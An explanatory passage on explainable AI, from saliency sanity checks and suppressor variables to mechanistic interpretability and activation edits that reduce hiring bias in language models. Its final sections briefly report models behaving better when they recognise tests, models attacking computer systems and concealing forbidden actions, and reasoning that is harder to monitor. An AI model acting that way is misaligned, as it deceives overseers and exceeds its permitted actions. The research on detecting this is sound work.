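A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If an explanation stays the same when random weights replace the trained ones, it can't be describing what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, turned this idea into a test for saliency maps, which show feature attributions as bright and dark areas of an image. For a simple model such as f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, an explanation based on the gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so it changes when the weights do. For a deep network, the tester randomises the layers either cumulatively or one at a time, leaving the others as trained, and compares the maps before and after.

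*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the model's weights. Both had done well on other measures of quality. A map can look convincing just because it outlines the objects in a picture, which an edge-detecting filter can do without any model. Another test retrains the network on shuffled labels, which should also change the map.

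Failing the test does not necessarily mean that a method is unreliable. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. When an image contains a single object, maps from a trained network and one with random weights may look alike because there is only one object to outline.

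Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier and took the large change in the maps as evidence that they show what the model relies on. But passing the test shows only that the explanation depends on the model. A method that reported every weight with its sign reversed would also pass, even though its explanations would always be wrong.

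### Removing what the explanation highlights

If an input matters to a model, removing it should make the predictions worse. In pixel flipping, a tester obscures the pixels that a map highlights and measures how far accuracy falls. Permutation importance shuffles one input's values among all the cases. If the lender shuffled the addresses of its 1,000 applicants, the people it approved would repay 72% of the time instead of 80%. Shuffling the answers to a question about group would change nothing, because the rule doesn't use them.

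Removing part of an input may also make a model less accurate because the altered input is unlike anything in its training data. Some testers therefore train a new model without that part and compare the two models' accuracy. This avoids the unfamiliar inputs, but it measures how accurate a model can be without that part, which may not reflect how the original model used it.

### Repeating the explanation

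Users can also run the explanation method again, try it on a nearly identical case, or retrain the model and explain the new version. If two runs on the same model and the same case disagree, the difference comes from the method, and drawing more samples may reduce it. Agreement alone is little evidence that an explanation is correct, because a method that always named the first entry on the form would give the same answer every time.

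When explanations differ between retrained models, each may still be accurate. Suppose the lender's form asks for both part of town and postcode, and each postcode lies wholly in the north or the south. One training run might produce a rule that uses part of town and the next a rule that uses postcode, yet both rules would give everyone the same score. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs overlap like this, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, where complete means that every pair of inputs is put in order. A faithful ranking puts part of town first for one of the lender's rules and postcode first for the other, but a stable ranking must use the same order for both. The only way to avoid this conflict is to rank the two inputs as tied, which makes the ranking incomplete.

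### Building data with a known answer

The most demanding check tests explanations on data in which the tester has decided which features matter. For example, researchers have added artificial lesions to real brain scans so that they know which parts of each image a correct explanation should highlight. Such data can't reproduce everything about a real application, so this check is more useful for ruling out bad methods than for confirming good ones.

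The tester also has to define what counts as a correct explanation. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) propose that, at a minimum, a method should assign importance to an input only if that input is statistically related to the target, the quantity the model predicts. Most popular methods fail this condition because they assign importance to suppressor variables, inputs that carry no information about the target but help the model remove noise from another input that does.

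Haufe and colleagues give a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure varies with age, a model can predict the disease better if it adjusts each reading for the patient's age. Age then improves the prediction even though a patient's age alone gives no information about the disease.

Their simplest mathematical example has two inputs. The target is Y, the second input X₂ is unrelated to it, and the first input is

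X₁ = Y − X₂

The best model adds the two inputs, since X₁ + X₂ = Y. Suppose all three quantities average zero, and in one case Y = 1 and X₂ = 3, so X₁ = −2. For a model that adds its inputs, SHAP with averaging over everyone gives each input its distance from the average, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same result. X₁ gets −2 and X₂ gets +3, which add up to the output of 1. X₂ gets the larger share even though it has no relation to the target, and X₁, the only informative input, seems to count against the prediction.

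*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same problem in simulations with SHAP, LIME and several other methods. It also warns that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors distort explanations in practice, since the effect may vary a great deal between fields.

The attribution passes the other checks despite the mistake. It changes when the weights change, and it is stable because retraining produces the same best model. It also passes removal tests. Suppose Y has a variance of 1 and X₂ has a variance of 9, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The intact model makes no errors. The table shows the model's average squared error after each kind of removal.

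| Removal | X₁ removed | X₂ removed |
|---|---|---|
| Set the input to zero | 10 | 9 |
| Shuffle the input among cases | 20 | 18 |
| Train a new linear model without it | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Removing X₂ worsens predictions almost as much as removing X₁, so a tester would conclude that the attribution was right to give X₂ a large share. Yet a model with only X₂ can do no better than guess the average. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived formulas for a more general version with noisy inputs in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023). In that version, both pixel flipping and permutation importance give credit to the suppressor whenever the noise in the two inputs is correlated.

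Suppressors can mislead anyone who uses attributions to look for bias. In the earlier red-car example, the insurer added race to make its prices fair, and race was a suppressor. It had no relation to accidents, but an attribution method would have given it a share of the price. An auditor who took that share as proof of discrimination might have told the insurer to go back to the unfair model.

### Correct about the function

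Readable models have the same problem, even one as simple as X₁ + X₂. Both of its weights are 1, which suggests that the inputs are equally informative. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) makes the same point with a model whose weights are 1 and −1. A model with few inputs leaves less to examine, but any of those inputs could still be a suppressor. The formula shows how the model uses X₂, but explaining why that helps requires knowledge of the data.

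Defenders of attribution can reply that the method has made no mistake, since raising the entry for X₂ by 1 and leaving X₁ alone does raise the output by 1. In the terms of *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), SHAP with averaging over everyone is "true to the model", and the model does use X₂. The mistake is to read "X₂ contributed +3" as "X₂ is evidence about Y".

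This reply is correct and useful to an engineer who wants to know which inputs the model needs. It doesn't help a doctor who compares the highlighted inputs with the known signs of a disease, because the doctor might reject a good model for using age. It also doesn't show what would happen if X₂ itself changed. If X₂ actually rose from 3 to 4, X₁ would fall from −2 to −3 and the output would stay at 1.

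Switching to the conditional version of SHAP doesn't solve the problem either. If Y and X₂ follow bell curves with the variances above, knowing only that X₂ = 3 leaves the expected output at 0. Knowing only that X₁ = −2 lowers it to −0.2, and knowing both gives 1. The shares are therefore

X₁: ½(−0.2 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.4

X₂: ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 + 0.2) = 0.6

The suppressor still gets more credit, because X₂ becomes informative once X₁ is known.

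Haufe and colleagues favour methods such as Pattern, which measures how each input varies with the model's output across many cases. In this example, Pattern gives X₂ a score of exactly zero. But if an engineer dropped X₂ for that reason, the error of the best linear model would rise from 0 to 0.9, even after retraining. Pattern identifies the inputs related to the target, while SHAP describes how the model uses its inputs. A user has to decide which of these they need before checking whether an explanation is correct.

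### What attribution methods cannot guarantee

Even a user who wants to know only about the function may learn less from an attribution than it seems to offer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties. A method is complete, in a different sense from a complete ranking, if its shares add up to the gap between the output and the average output over a set of comparison cases:

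Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)]

An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's share depends only on that input's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Suppose a lender scores applicants on savings alone, and an applicant with £2,000 scores 0.6. In one model, the score rises steadily from 0.55 at £1,500 to 0.65 at £2,500. In another, it falls from 0.65 to 0.55 over the same range. Both models give 0.3 to someone with no savings and 0.6 to someone with £10,000, and the score changes linearly between the stated points. If the comparison cases are three people with £0, £2,000 and £10,000, the average score is 0.5 under either model. A complete method must therefore give savings a share of +0.1 in both. The applicant can't tell from that number whether saving another £100 would raise or lower the score.

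The theorem generalises this example. Imagine a user who has some rule for deciding from an attribution which of two behaviours a model has, such as rising or falling near this case. Specificity is the rule's chance of being right when the first behaviour holds, and sensitivity is its chance when the second holds, each measured on the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method, and any such rule,

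specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin would score 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit. The result holds only if some comparison cases lie outside the range being asked about and the class of models is flexible enough to bend as in the savings example. Neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and attribution works for linear models.

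This describes worst cases, so trained models might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten neural networks on each. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the case being explained, including plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

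The theorem matters because people draw these conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as evidence that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit. But a feature can have a large effect and still get a Shapley value of zero if the model's behaviour elsewhere cancels that effect out.

They recommend asking the model directly. To find out whether it responds to an input, a user can change that input at random n times within a distance δ and look for a change in output larger than ε. If the output never changes more than L times as fast as the input, this test never raises a false alarm, and its chance of detecting a real response is at least

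1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance. The number of queries needed grows quickly when inputs have to change together, and ten inputs need roughly 20,000 for a chance of about 90%. The paired tests described earlier follow the same approach, with a question narrow enough to keep the number of queries down.

### Which models an explanation rules out

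Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation of one decision supports any conclusion about how the model treats other people. In the version of their paper dated 30 November 2026, they start with F, the set of functions that the recipient considers possible. Learning the model's output for one case, x₀, narrows this to F_predict, the functions that give that output. Learning the explanation narrows it further to F_explain, the functions that would also produce that explanation.

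Ruling out a single function is not enough, because the functions that remain might still allow every possible set of decisions about other people. Günther and colleagues therefore draw a random sample S of n cases and compare the outputs that each set of functions could give on it. An explanation is informative if

P( F_explain|_S ⊊ F_predict|_S ) > 0

The symbol |_S restricts the functions to the sample, and ⊊ means that the first set is a proper subset of the second. So there must be some chance of drawing a sample for which the explanation rules out a pattern of outputs that was possible before.

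The answer depends on what the recipient already knows about the model. Several results concern decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions used for any case.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function with a limited gradient that changes at a limited rate |
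| SHAP, averaging over everyone | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest | None of the classes above | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

A decision tree of unlimited depth can put each person in a sample in their own tiny region and give them any score without changing the SHAP values for x₀. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight regions, so fixing the score in one limits how the tree can score people elsewhere. A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest is informative because everyone closer to x₀ must get the same decision, but practical search methods rarely offer that guarantee.

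Smoothness helps in a similar way. Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant that with £3,000 in savings, all else equal, the score would have been 0.8, against a cutoff of 0.7. From this alone, the applicant can't infer the score of someone with £3,100. But if the lender also guarantees that a £100 change in savings never changes the score by more than 0.01, then every otherwise identical applicant with between £2,000 and £4,000 must score above 0.7.

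An explanation can be accurate but uninformative. If a model adds up separate functions of each input, SHAP correctly reports how far each function's value at x₀ is above or below its average. But if those functions can jump up and down without limit, the report doesn't rule out anything about the next applicant. Günther and colleagues extend the negative results to any finite number of explanations, so collecting more doesn't help.

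Günther and colleagues use a strict standard that counts only what a recipient can rule out with certainty. Someone who thinks a model's outputs are unlikely to change erratically between similar inputs may reasonably learn something from an explanation that is uninformative by this definition. The researchers leave such probable conclusions for later work, and they treat informativeness as a minimum requirement that doesn't guarantee usefulness. Still, their results suggest that a lender should publish limits on its model's complexity along with its explanations.

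Another option is to restrict the model until a computer can prove things about it. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, trained small networks to read handwritten digits, using only weights of 0 and 1, or −1, 0 and 1. A logic solver then finds a set of pixels that guarantees the network's answer, but would no longer do so if any pixel were dropped. Unlike SHAP, this method always leaves out pixels that are completely irrelevant to the network. It may still include a suppressor, which is relevant to the network but unrelated to the target.

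### Whether people find the flaw

An explanation could pass every technical check and still not help anyone notice that a model is defective. The students described earlier noticed from LIME's explanations that a wolf classifier relied on snow. But snow is easy to recognise, and real flaws may be harder to see. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a flaw that the user doesn't know to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

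They planted misleading signals in the training images for three tasks: estimating a child's stage of bone development from hand X-rays, grading knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added a hospital tag to every image of a child who had not reached puberty. In other versions, the signal was a striped pattern or a blurred background. To test whether a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had put in another category. They called a model flawed if this switched more than 85% of its answers to the category linked to the signal, and normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

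They then scored how similar the saliency maps were to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. These are the results for hand X-rays containing the tag.

| Method | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

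The maps highlight the tag when the model relies on it, but they also highlight it to a fair degree when the model ignores it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the ideal map better for the normal model (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). A user who saw a bright tag could therefore easily conclude that a sound model relies on it. A user who had only images without the tag could not notice it at all. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on a blurred background.

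In the second part of the study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before. Only some learned in advance that the model might rely on a spurious signal. The median ratings of the flawed model were as follows.

| What participants saw with the predictions | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
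| No explanation | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

People who saw explanations rated the flawed model at least a point lower than people who saw only predictions. But the typical participant gave it a 3, the middle of the scale, and so was undecided about a model that should have been rejected. Only people who had been warned and saw concept scores decided against it. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on a feature that the user defines, such as the tag, so they can reveal a flaw only if someone has thought to test for it.

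*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some types of explanation may be effective at revealing an unknown flaw, and proposes a measure for comparing all types in such cases. But a measurable difference between a sound model's explanations and a flawed model's is of limited use to someone who has only one model and doesn't know whether it is flawed.

Explanations may also make people too willing to follow a model. Haufe and colleagues cite a growing number of studies in which explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and AI. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people tended to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Part of the problem may be what designers choose to show. Afroogh and colleagues describe a review by Hoffman of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021, most of which did little to help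 users understand the AI. Systems that adapted to users through interaction helped most but were the least common.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) report in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that explanations can be made to present a biased model as fair. This gives a regulator a further reason to query the lender's model directly.

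## Looking inside the model

A regulator who submits test applications learns how the model treats only those applications. Reading the model's rule shows how it treats every case, provided the rule is short enough to read. The lender's rule takes one line, but most models are far larger. The alternatives are to train a model that people can read or to study the parts of a model that is too large to read.

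### Models built to be readable

Rudin argues that courts and hospitals should use readable models, because mistakes there can cost people their liberty or health. Part of the argument is that explaining a model with a second, simpler one can mislead people. If the two models agree on 90% of cases, one person in ten gets an explanation based on a rule that would have decided their case differently. Readable rules also make clerical errors easier to catch. A typing mistake in one of the many factors behind a COMPAS score could go unnoticed, but a defendant could easily check the two facts that Rudin's three-rule list uses.

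Very different kinds of model often do about equally well on data whose columns already mean something, such as age, so Rudin rejects the usual objection that readable models are less accurate on such data. When many models fit nearly as well as the best one, there is a fair chance that at least one of them is readable. That is a reason to look for one, though the search can be hard and may fail. The argument is weaker for photographs, where a single pixel means so little that no short rule about pixels would identify a tumour.

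A medical case from the 1990s shows what a readable model can and can't reveal. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a program that learned readable rules from the records produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. The researchers decided against the neural network because it might have learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody had noticed.

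Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, later trained a model on 14,199 pneumonia patients that was both accurate and readable. It adds up a separate function of each input, plus functions of some pairs of inputs:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ_i f_i(x_i) + Σ_{i,j} f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here p is the predicted probability of death. A doctor can view the whole model as a series of graphs. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but because asthma had its own function, an expert could correct that function by hand.

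To see why it needed correcting, suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it, while 11% of other patients die. A model that gives asthmatics a 5% risk is right as long as hospitals keep giving them intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would pick the asthmatics first, and 20% of them would die. The model estimates how often asthmatics died under the old policy, but the hospital needs to know how many would die if it sent them home.

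The graph showed that the model linked asthma to survival, but not why the link existed. It could have looked the same if asthmatic patients had survived more often because they were used to watching their breathing and went to hospital sooner. The doctors explained the link from their knowledge of how hospitals treated these patients.

Readable design is harder to achieve in language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by the company Guide Labs, a model called Steerling-8B. It has 8 billion adjustable numbers and was trained to fill in masked words. Its calculation passes through a layer of named concepts before it outputs a word. To train that layer, the team built a system that derived more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used them to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

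The model gives every candidate word a raw score, called a logit, and is designed so that each concept adds a separate amount to it. If the logit for "refuse" is 2.2, the breakdown might be 1.5 from a concept for debt, 0.4 from one for missed payments and 0.3 from an unnamed part of the model. The amounts add up exactly to the logit, so the breakdown doesn't depend on a second model imitating the first correctly. Turning down the debt concept changes the output directly. Because the model has seen masked words throughout training, masking part of an input doesn't produce the unfamiliar inputs that make many removal tests unreliable.

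Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer, across a roughly thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. These are the developer's own results, but they weaken the assumption that a readable language model must perform poorly. The exact sum covers only the last step, though. A large, conventional network still determines how active each concept is, and the sum doesn't explain how.

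### Reading and editing activations

Companies build most large language models without such a layer. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the site where the AI company publishes its research on model internals, states that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying a network's components and how they combine. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes this as a bottom-up approach.

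Researchers who look inside a model study its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token. Researchers can record these numbers or overwrite them during a run. They often look for a direction, a combination of the numbers that rises or falls with some concept. A feature is one such direction or group of directions, and a circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a task.

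The table applies the causal ladder to the main methods, as Joshi and colleagues recommend, using their example of a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Method | Operation | Output | Rung | What it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a simple classifier to predict a label from activations | An accuracy | Seeing | Refusal is readable from this layer |
| Sparse autoencoder | Rewrite activations as a longer list, mostly zeros | Candidate features | Seeing | This feature tends to be active when the model refuses |
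| Ablation | Set some activations to zero or to their average | A change in behaviour | Doing | Without this part, the model refuses less |
| Activation patching | Copy activations from one run into another | A change in behaviour | Doing | Copying this part from a refused prompt makes the model refuse another |
| Steering | Add a direction to the activations | A change in behaviour | Doing | Adding this direction makes refusal more common |
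| Attribution graph | Trace contributions between features for one prompt | A diagram | A hypothesis that needs an intervention to test it | These features seem to have led to this refusal |

A small network shows why the rungs matter. Suppose the lender replaces its rule with a network that reads the whole form. One internal unit, t, is 1 for applicants from the north and 0 for those from the south. Another, g, is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. The score is 0.6 + 0.2t, so g has no effect on it.

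A probe on g predicts the applicant's group perfectly. A probe on t also does better than chance, because guessing A for every northerner and B for every southerner is right for 700 of the 1,000 applicants. Neither result means that the network uses group. Similarly, if a probe predicts refusal from h, the activations at some layer, this shows that P(refusal | h) differs from P(refusal). Joshi and colleagues point out that an earlier layer might encode a confounder, a different concept that affects both h and refusal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) also discusses the problem that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

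Interventions can show which activation affects the scores in the lender's network. Setting g to zero changes no scores, while setting t to zero lowers every northerner's score from 0.8 to 0.6. To patch an activation, a researcher could run the network on a northerner's form, record t, and copy that value into the run for the refused woman. Her score would rise to 0.8. In Joshi and colleagues' notation, these experiments estimate P(refusal | do(h := h̃)), the chance of refusal when someone replaces the activations with chosen values h̃. Patching has the advantage of using values from a real run, whereas zero may be a value the network never normally produces.

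Steering adds a multiple α of a direction d to an activation a, giving a + αd. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a practical use in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but the model was also better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. This is evidence that whatever the direction represents was lowering the measured rate. However, Joshi and colleagues cite research in which steering along a direction didn't reliably change behaviour, even though probes using the same direction were highly accurate.

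Sparse autoencoders tackle a different difficulty, which is that a researcher may not know what to look for. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a small extra network that turns the activations a into a longer list f, then turns f back into an approximation â. In a common version, training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i|

The first term keeps the approximation close, the second pushes most entries of f to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that each entry will then stand for one recognisable thing. Often another language model reads the passages where an entry is active and writes a label, such as "requests about weapons". The label scores well if it can be used to predict where the entry will be active in new text. This evidence is all on the bottom rung, so finding out whether the entry influences refusal requires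 an intervention, such as turning the entry off.

An attribution graph links such features for a single prompt. Researchers replace parts of the network with a more readable approximation, then calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. Because the approximation may be wrong, they check the graph by changing features in the original network. In one case, Anthropic researchers gave Claude Haiku 3.5 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". They found that features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were active before the model began the second line.

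On the top rung, a researcher asks about one particular run. Suppose a user has tricked a model into answering a harmful prompt. The researcher can look for a change in the activations that would have produced a refusal and test it by rerunning the prompt, but the answer holds only for that run. Joshi and colleagues give sparse autoencoders as one example of researchers claiming more than the evidence supports. Researchers describe the autoencoders' features as the model's own concepts, although the training procedure shows only that they are one economical way to rewrite the activations.

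Intervening on a model's activations, like changing an entry on the form, provides causal evidence only about the model. If someone switched off the part of a neural network that responds to asthma, the predicted risk of death might rise. That would show that the network relied on asthma, but it would provide no evidence about how asthma affects pneumonia.

### Editing race and gender in a hiring model

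Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used an internal edit to investigate and reduce hiring bias. They first tested commercial and open models on pairs of résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. With simple prompts like those in earlier studies, the instructions seemed to work, and the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero.

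They then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, but kept the same instructions against bias. The gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 points to 11 in one open model, Mistral Small 24B. With details of Meta added, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these models to reason before they decided removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The largest gap in any test was 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, as Arcuschin and colleagues also found later.

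The models' stated reasoning did not reveal this bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never cited race or gender as a factor. An auditor who relied on the stated reasons, or on the simple prompts, would have passed these models.

To edit the open models, Karvonen and Marks first had to find out how each one represented race and gender. They ran it on an existing set of artificial decision scenarios, and for each layer computed the average activation for each group, r₊ and r₋. The direction for race or gender is the difference between the two averages, with each entry divided by its standard deviation σ:

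d = (r₊ − r₋)/(σ + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. They scaled d to a length of 1 to get u. An activation's position along u is its projection, written ⟨v, u⟩, and the neutral point b is halfway between the projections of the two averages:

b = ½(⟨r₊, u⟩ + ⟨r₋, u⟩)

Whenever the model processes a résumé, the edit moves each activation v to that neutral point:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

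Suppose the average activations for Black and white candidates project to 9 and 7, so b is 8. If one candidate's activation projects to 9.5, the edit subtracts 1.5 along u and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. Every candidate's activation then projects to 8 on the race direction. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender, at every layer and for every token. Setting the projection to zero would be simpler, but in this example zero is far from the values the network normally handles. In early trials, zeroing damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers.

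The edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. The directions came from artificial scenarios, but they also worked on real résumés and with different companies. By contrast, Karvonen and Marks cite a study by Nguyen and Tan (2025) in which a related method roughly halved the bias in two smaller models but worked poorly when the wording of the prompts changed.

Another test removed the names from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni technology network. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, signalled a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white and in the same two cities, signalled a white one. The open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit largely removed this gap too.

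College is a proxy for race here. Colleges also differ in prestige and in other ways, so a paired test alone can't establish which difference mattered. But Karvonen and Marks had found the race direction without using colleges, and editing it shrank the gap. This suggests that much of the college's effect passed through the same internal representation as the other signals of race. A proxy can also affect a model's output without passing through such a representation. In the lender's small network, for example, fixing g at a neutral value would leave the gap in approval rates unchanged.

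An edit might reduce bias only because it damages the model in general, for instance by making its answers more random. Karvonen and Marks therefore ran the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before and after the edit.

| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
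| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The losses are small except for Gemma 3 12B. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. The edit is therefore unlikely to have narrowed the gaps by damaging the models generally.

The experiment's result belongs on the second rung of the ladder. In these open models and with these prompts, activity along the two directions influenced interview decisions, and most of the measured gap depended on it. Because the edit covers all layers at once, it doesn't show where a model turns that activity into a decision. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about the commercial models, which Karvonen and Marks could test only from outside. Their study treated race and gender as two categories each, and its prompts typically left out detailed job descriptions.

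The origin of the preference remains unknown. Karvonen and Marks tested whether phrases in Meta's description such as "people from all backgrounds" had led the models to favour Black and female candidates. They removed the phrases and retested the three commercial models, but the gaps were about as large as before. The preference might come from the text the models first learned from, from later training against discrimination, or from both. An edit to the finished network works the same way in each case, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right.

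### When several accounts fit

A successful intervention can still leave several accounts of what the network does. Suppose the lender's network has two units, t₁ and t₂, that both equal 1 for the north and 0 for the south, and the score is

0.6 + 0.2 × max(t₁, t₂)

A researcher who looks for the smallest circuit that reproduces the scores could keep t₁, switch off t₂, and get all 1,000 scores right. Another could keep t₂, switch off t₁, and do equally well. Each might publish a diagram of their circuit as the only one for creditworthiness. A third researcher who switched off one unit at a time would see no change in either case and might conclude that neither unit mattered. Switching off both lowers every northerner's score to 0.6, which shows that the network needs one of the two units but not both.

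Méloux and colleagues (2025) found this problem in small networks that they could search thoroughly. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one valid interpretation. Several algorithms could also pass the causal tests that researchers use to match an algorithm to a network. Larger networks have more parts to combine and are much harder to search, so it is risky to assume that the first circuit found is the only one, even if it reproduces every output.

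The same doubt applies to labels. If every northerner in the training data pays a high rent, "lives in the north" and "pays a high rent" describe t equally well. Separating them requires a case where one changes without the other. Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts whose sentiment always changes with their topic. A method that learns from those texts may recover a real direction of change in the network, but it can't show whether that direction represents sentiment or topic. Likewise, the race direction in the hiring models could include other things that varied with race in the artificial scenarios.

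A high score for a label may not show that the network learned the feature. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues (2025), who applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights and found that automated label scores could still be high. Some saliency maps failed the scrambling test in much the same way. One likely reason for the high scores is that text has patterns of its own, and some of them survive a pass through a random network. A label such as "words about weather" could then predict an entry's activity well even in an untrained network. Researchers can guard against this by also scoring labels on a randomised copy of the network, and by checking whether the feature affects the output.

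Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they allow, and which other explanations would fit the same evidence. How much these other explanations matter depends on the purpose. A company that wants to reduce a hiring gap may be satisfied with any edit that does so reliably, but a regulator who wants to know whether a decision relied on race needs to rule out the possibility that the edited direction also represents something else, such as social class. Joshi and colleagues accept that methods can be useful without settling such questions, and cite work in which grandmasters improved by learning concepts taken from a chess program. But they caution that success in one setting gives little reason to expect success in another unless someone can say what the method found.

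### From full explanation to safety tools

Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had shifted its focus from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. One reason was that the team had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, and they mostly did not. Nanda and colleagues still consider the autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

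Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. A complete account of the mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. The team now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it also studies models at different levels of abstraction.

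Another reason for the change is that recent models have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know why. The models' written reasoning is also becoming a less dependable record. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly.

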